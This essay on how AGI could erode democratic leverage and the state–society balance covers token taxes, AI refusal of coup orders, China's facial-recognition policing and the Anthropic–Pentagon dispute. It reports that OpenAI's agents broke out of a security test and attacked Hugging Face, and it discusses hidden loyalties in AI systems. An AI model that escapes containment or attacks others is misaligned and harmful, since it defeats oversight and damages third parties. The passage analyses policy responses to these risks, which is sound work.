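Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that political power depends on work. Since 2011, Britain has usually raised the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest, but it froze child benefit for much of the 2010s. Children and most pensioners don't have jobs, but pensioners vote in large numbers.

This suggests that votes can protect people who have little economic leverage. But pensioners also have savings, working relatives and the sympathy of younger people who expect to grow old. Their state also needs the cooperation of workers, who expect it to honour elections. Nobody has yet seen what happens when almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

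Established democracies have also proved durable. *Why Democracies Survive* uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that economic development and competition between parties sustain democracy, and that democracies that backslid have survived more often than they have broken down. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates an extremely low risk of democratic breakdown in the United States. The country has since declined sharply on V-Dem's index, but this does not refute the estimate, because a democracy can weaken a great deal without breaking down.

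These findings are good reasons not to expect a sudden collapse in a rich democracy such as Norway, which has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. They are weaker evidence about a world with AGI, because they all come from countries whose governments needed human workers and soldiers. Development may protect democracy partly because it makes those people more valuable.

A law can restrain a ruler because judges, officials and police officers are willing to enforce it. In 1870 the United States amended its constitution to forbid states to deny anyone the vote because of race. After federal troops withdrew from the South in 1877, Southern states used violence, taxes and literacy tests to keep most Black citizens from voting for generations, even though the amendment remained in the constitution.

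Acemoglu presents a model, based on his later work with Robinson, in which formal voting rights can fail in this way. The vote gives citizens more power, but a small elite responds by spending more on informal influence. Under some conditions the elite spends just enough to cancel the citizens' advantage, so policy is as likely to favour the elite as it was before democracy. AI that made influence cheaper would help the elite. The model also has a better outcome, in which voting gives citizens so much power that the elite stops trying to offset it and democracy lasts. Votes therefore give citizens some power, but how much depends on what it costs the elite to counter them.

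### Taxes and ownership

If citizens' leverage over rulers is likely to fade, they could use it now to secure protections for later. But a ruler who no longer needs them might cancel those protections.

*Position* proposes a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. A token is a small piece of text or other data that a model processes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that billed a customer $1 would pay the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final use, so a business that bought AI to supply another business would not pay. The country where people used the AI would collect the tax, which would help countries without AI companies.

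To prevent cheating on the tax, cloud companies would check how many tokens a model had used. If they could not verify the number from outside, they would apply an average rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system itself. People who run models on their own computers could still avoid the tax. The paper leaves this problem for further research.

A token tax could pay for hospitals and pensions after income tax revenue falls. It would not restore citizens' leverage, because the government would still not depend on them for money. The paper recommends that legislators pass the tax before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. Acting early would help, but a later government could keep collecting the tax and stop spending it on the public.

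Shared ownership could give people an income that the government does not control, depending on who holds the shares. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans could vote against him at the next election, a remedy people would lose if their votes no longer counted.

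Giving citizens shares would make confiscation more visible and give them grounds to sue. But they might sell too soon. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and ownership became concentrated among a few people. A rule against selling would prevent this, but shareholders would still need courts that the government obeyed.

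### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Taxes and shares protect people's incomes, but restoring the restraint that soldiers and officials provide would require AI systems that can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to establish rules against AI assisting with coups, and to audit systems for secret loyalties. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. In it, the company compares AI to the "many hands" that seizures of power have needed, and instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately.

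Refusal is hard to guarantee, because whoever controls a model may be able to retrain it or replace it with one that obeys. What counts as a lawful order can also change. In March 1933 the German parliament, under intimidation and with many members in prison or in hiding, gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself. A system that checked only whether an order had a legal basis might have obeyed him from then on.

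Human soldiers also differ from one another. When a commander orders 1,000 of them to fire on a crowd, some may refuse, and others may follow their example. A thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same decision. If that decision was right, nobody could divide or intimidate them, but a single flaw or hidden loyalty would affect every copy. An army could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and letting courts and the legislature inspect them, though this would make the systems slower and more expensive.

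Keeping people in a few essential positions would be simpler. A law could require human officers to authorise the use of force inside the country, and human technicians to approve changes to military AI. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role as stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. But requiring human approval in domestic policing would cost much less than requiring it across the whole economy, and domestic forces do not have to match the speed of a foreign army. The officers authorising force would need enough information to judge an order and enough legal protection to refuse it.

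## The balance between state and society

People can lose their freedom to a government too strong for them to control, or to criminals and private powers that a weak government cannot restrain. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only while state and society are both strong and check each other. AI could threaten the liberal order by strengthening either side more than the other.

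### How the corridor works

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson plot a country's history as a path on a chart. The vertical axis is the power of the state, meaning its ability to tax, keep order and carry out decisions. The horizontal axis is the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and act together. They call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's book. A despotic Leviathan, as in China, dominates a weak society. An absent Leviathan, as in Somalia, cannot enforce laws or protect anyone's rights. The corridor runs diagonally between these two extremes.

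The state and society both have to grow more powerful because each gives the other a reason to grow. As the British state raised more revenue and hired more officials between 1758 and 1833, people who had protested about local grievances began to form national associations.

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) model this idea as a contest between society and an elite that controls the state. Each side invests in its own power, which decays without upkeep. The stronger side usually wins, though the weaker side sometimes wins by luck, and the winner takes all of the country's income. Each side gains most from investing when the two are evenly matched, because a little extra power could then decide the result.

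In an example with invented numbers, state and society each have power between 0 and 1. An extra unit of power brings a benefit of 1 minus the gap between the two sides, and upkeep takes 0.5 per unit. While the gap is below 0.5, both sides keep investing until they reach 1. If the gap is larger, neither side finds the upkeep worthwhile. The weaker side falls to zero and stays there, because power is hard to rebuild from a low level, and the stronger side settles at 0.5. A despotic state therefore ends up less capable than one facing a strong society, since nobody forces it to improve.

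Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with three European countries. In 1600 the Swiss cantons and Brandenburg, the core of what became Prussia, both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, but Brandenburg had a stronger central state. Prussia became despotic, while Switzerland developed a capable state that answered to its people. Montenegro had mountains and clans like Switzerland's, but it started without a state and hardly built one before the twentieth century. Three chosen cases cannot prove the theory, but they show how small early differences might grow.

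### What the state can see

Bullock and colleagues apply the idea of the corridor to AGI. Their first concern is legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how easily a state can see and record what people do. Governments register births and make companies file accounts because they need this information to tax and regulate.

Until recently, a shortage of staff protected people from surveillance even when the state had the records. A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. AI can watch continuously and match the footage to tax, phone and payment records.

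Citizens can also use AI to hide from the state, for instance by creating complicated financial structures or false identities. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" but do not say who would win it. They note that electronic payments helped suppress black markets in countries like India, while Bitcoin gave money launderers new options.

The arms race may affect people unequally. Hiding from the state takes money, skill and constant care, so a tax evader with good advisers will probably do it better than a nurse who goes to a demonstration. The state could end up monitoring ordinary people closely while learning very little about powerful ones.

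### Perfect enforcement

Cheap monitoring also lets governments punish minor offences that they used to overlook. Bullock and colleagues call the extreme case "perfect enforcement". Their example is Tesla's 2022 recall of driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. In their account, the software had learned to do this from human drivers, and regulators then held it to a standard that would seem draconian for people.

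According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla designed the rolling stop as a feature that drivers had to switch on. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the car detected no moving traffic or pedestrians nearby and every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 or less. Tesla knew of no crashes linked to the feature. After two meetings with NHTSA, it voluntarily disabled the feature on 53,822 cars.

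The recall shows how easily a regulator can deal with conduct that a company has written into software, because one update changes every car. It is not a case of AI surveillance catching small offences, but a government could use software updates in the same way to make some offences impossible instead of punishing them afterwards.

Perfect enforcement would also make many existing penalties absurdly harsh. In a hypothetical town, 10,000 drivers each roll through a stop sign once a week, and the police fine 500 of them a year at $150 each. The chance of a fine is one in 1,040 per offence, so each offence costs a driver about 14 cents on average. If cameras caught every offence, a driver who kept doing it would owe $7,800 a year. Legislators set the fine on the assumption that the police would miss nearly everyone. Bullock and colleagues see a benefit here, since automated enforcement would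 expose bad laws and press legislators to fix them.

Some bad laws changed because people could break them. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. If the police had caught every offender, many of the people whose lives helped persuade others that the law was wrong would have been in prison.

A government that detects every offence can choose which ones to punish. It could ignore its supporters' unpaid parking fines and late tax returns and prosecute its critics for the same offences. Each prosecution would be lawful, and a judge who saw one case at a time might never notice the pattern.

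### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already strengthens a state against its citizens comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. According to ScienceBlog, the study used 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

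Local police bought more of the software in the three months after unrest. Economic change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, but the economists found a similar result when they used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Weather affects whether people protest but gives the police little other reason to buy software.

It is harder to tell whether the software prevents protests. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more software could have more protests even if it prevents some. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied the effect of weather that favoured protest. Such weather produced less unrest in areas where the police already had more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that policing explains the result, rather than local wealth or modern administration.

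Police forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This fits the worry that rulers will need fewer people who could refuse an order. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products (48.6 percent) than it otherwise would have, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in China thus helps pay for products that other governments can buy.

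Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China is stable mainly because of AI. Chinese society was weak long before the police bought these systems, so the study shows that AI can help keep a country outside the corridor, but not that it can push a liberal democracy out of it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The United States is a less settled case. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, but they later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the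 military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

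On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse still expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

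The department has a democratic argument that a supplier with a veto over lawful military decisions would hold power no voter gave it, since voters elect the government and not Anthropic. Like any customer, the department can also refuse to buy on terms it dislikes. But the designation also limits what other companies may use, which goes further than ending a contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's wider concern that the government could punish any American company for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

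Until Congress closes a gap in the law, a promise to act lawfully is limited protection against mass surveillance. Since 2018 American police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, yet federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. This gap mattered less when analysts had time to study only a few people. With AI, an agency could piece together the movements of millions from data it had legally bought.

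One company's contract terms offer limited protection too, since the department can buy from other companies. In July 2025 it also gave Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### AI in private hands

Bullock and colleagues also fear the opposite outcome, in which private users adopt AGI faster than governments do. Officials would then struggle to enforce the law or run fair elections, and people would have less reason to accept their authority.

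The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 give a first indication of how this might look. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that organisations in Japan notified the privacy regulator of about 830 breaches in the first 16 days of October. That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, though AI may not have played a part in all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world for at least two months.

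These attacks do not yet show that states are losing control. The British agency found that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and it thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Governments can require banks and power companies to follow that practice. Some of the attackers also work for states. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October.

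Successful criminals also don't make society stronger in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense. A family whose hospital has lost its records to criminals is no better able to organise against the government, and may well ask it for more surveillance. Disorder caused by private AI could therefore help create a despotic state.

Companies hold a different kind of private power when governments depend on them as suppliers. When President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, he allowed the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The government could drop a supplier, but not immediately. A country with only one adequate supplier would be in a much weaker position. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and Ukraine had no comparable service.

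### How far governments still control AI companies

Two recent American measures suggest that governments can still make demands on AI companies but have few firm rules to apply to them.

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work without standards to check against. The companies will choose the auditors themselves.

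But "voluntary" may understate the government's influence. A company that has watched the Pentagon blacklist a competitor has reason to sign what the White House asks it to sign. The president gains power over the industry, but the public gets little assurance, because commitments that depend on the president's goodwill can change whenever the president wants something else.

California has used the courts instead. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, arguing that the company should have foreseen the attack and had inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Signing the accord was voluntary, but OpenAI cannot opt out of a lawsuit, and a judge will hear both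 sides in public. But the suit came four months after the attack and may take years. A court can compensate Hugging Face for stolen data, but it could not undo the harm if a future attack shut down a power grid in winter.

Governments therefore have more control over these companies than descriptions of an absent state imply. They are weak at preventing harm, which requires officials who understand the systems before anything goes wrong.

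### Remedies

Bullock and colleagues recommend measures against both dangers. To limit surveillance, they want technologies that let an agency learn one fact without seeing everything else. A tax office could confirm that someone's income is below a threshold without reading the person's bank statements. Humans would continue to supervise AI inside government, and developers would work on making its decisions easier to explain. To deal with private power, they suggest updating competition law, adapting regulation to AI that private groups use, and perhaps restricting access to the most dangerous abilities. They also want governments to rehearse crises and try out new institutions on a small scale first.

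Some of these proposals conflict. Encryption that protects a journalist from the police also protects a kidnapper, so the three authors suggest "authorized privacy piercing" under defined conditions. This would preserve the balance between state and society if the authorisation came from an independent judge who sometimes refuses, but not if it came from an official who answers to the president.

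Most of the measures also depend on the government adopting them, and a government that wants more control has little reason to do so. By the logic of the corridor, limits on the state last only if people outside it are strong enough to defend them. Bullock and colleagues come closest to this when they praise Community Notes, which lets users on X add corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, and anyone can inspect the code. But one company owns X and can switch the system off. Unions, local newspapers and civil liberties groups with their own money and technical staff would be harder to remove.

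### Can anyone measure the corridor?

Acemoglu and Robinson's book describes countries moving through the corridor but never plots their positions. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) used four AI models to plot 12 countries, mostly decade by decade up to 2020, at a total cost of about $15. For each period, the models listed the main events and then scored state and society from 0 to 10.

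The models placed most countries where the book does. Britain stays in the corridor throughout, Chile leaves it with the 1973 coup and later returns, and China ends with a dominant state. The main surprise was Zambia, which the models placed inside the corridor although Songhori had expected a weak state.

The scores are less reliable than they appear on the maps. The models' agreement about changes between periods was only about 0.66 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want more than 0.8. For most countries, changes in the state scores had almost no relation to V-Dem's ratings. The V-Dem rating Songhori used may be part of the reason, since it covers only control of territory and puts Iran in the 1880s near the top.

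A bigger problem is that the models had already learned the theory. When one of them scored Britain in the 1830s, its output included the fact that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as an example of a country in the corridor. A model that has learned the expected answer can't test the theory independently. The scores also end before ChatGPT, and Songhori drew the corridor's edges only as an illustration, so they can't show whether AI has moved a country out of the corridor.

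### Can it predict a direction?

Under the theory, the same change can have opposite effects in different countries, so it does not predict whether AI will make countries more or less free. In the invented numbers used earlier, both sides keep investing while the gap between their powers is below 0.5. Suppose society has a power of 0.6 in one country and the state has none. If AI adds 0.3 to the state, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and both sides begin to grow. In another country, where society has 0.4 and the state 0.7, the same addition widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.6, and society stops investing. AI tax collection might thus rescue a failing state but endanger a free country whose state is already strong.

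Researchers can test this theory. If two countries have equally strong societies and adopt the same surveillance system, the one with the stronger state should be more likely to become despotic. Finding no difference between them would count against the theory.

The model also suggests a danger that Bullock and colleagues do not discuss. The weaker side keeps investing partly because it might get lucky, as when a protest catches the police by surprise. Surveillance that predicts protests would reduce the role of luck. In the example, if luck could shift the result only half as far, the largest gap at which both sides keep investing would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. A country with a gap of 0.4 would then leave the corridor even though neither side's power had changed.

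### Where AI companies belong

AI companies are hard to place on the corridor's two axes, state power and social power, because one company could resist the state and strengthen it at the same time. Anthropic looks like part of society when it resists the Pentagon over surveillance, while a company that sells facial recognition to the police adds to the power of the state.

Acemoglu and Robinson's definition helps a little. They measure society's power by people's ability to organise for common goals, and a company's computing power adds nothing to that ability unless citizens can use it for their own purposes. If the companies were counted as part of society, a country with a strong state and three very rich AI companies would appear to be safely inside the corridor, even if its unions, parties and newspapers had collapsed. That would be misleading, because voters would have little influence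 over either the state or the companies, and the order would be hollowed.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes four actors instead: people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. Separating enterprises from people solves the problem of the three rich companies. Treating AI as an actor is more doubtful. It fits the attack on Hugging Face, which no person appears to have ordered, but it could give a company an excuse for what its AI does. California avoided this difficulty by suing OpenAI, which can pay damages and change how it tests its agents.

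The state, too, is made up of separate institutions that can oppose one another. In 2026 the Pentagon punished an AI company, and one federal court ruled against the Pentagon while another ruled for it. The same year, California sued a different AI company while the White House was arranging voluntary commitments with the industry. A chart with one line for "the state" hides these conflicts, which are among the main ways a liberal order keeps any one official from controlling both the government and the companies that supply its AI.
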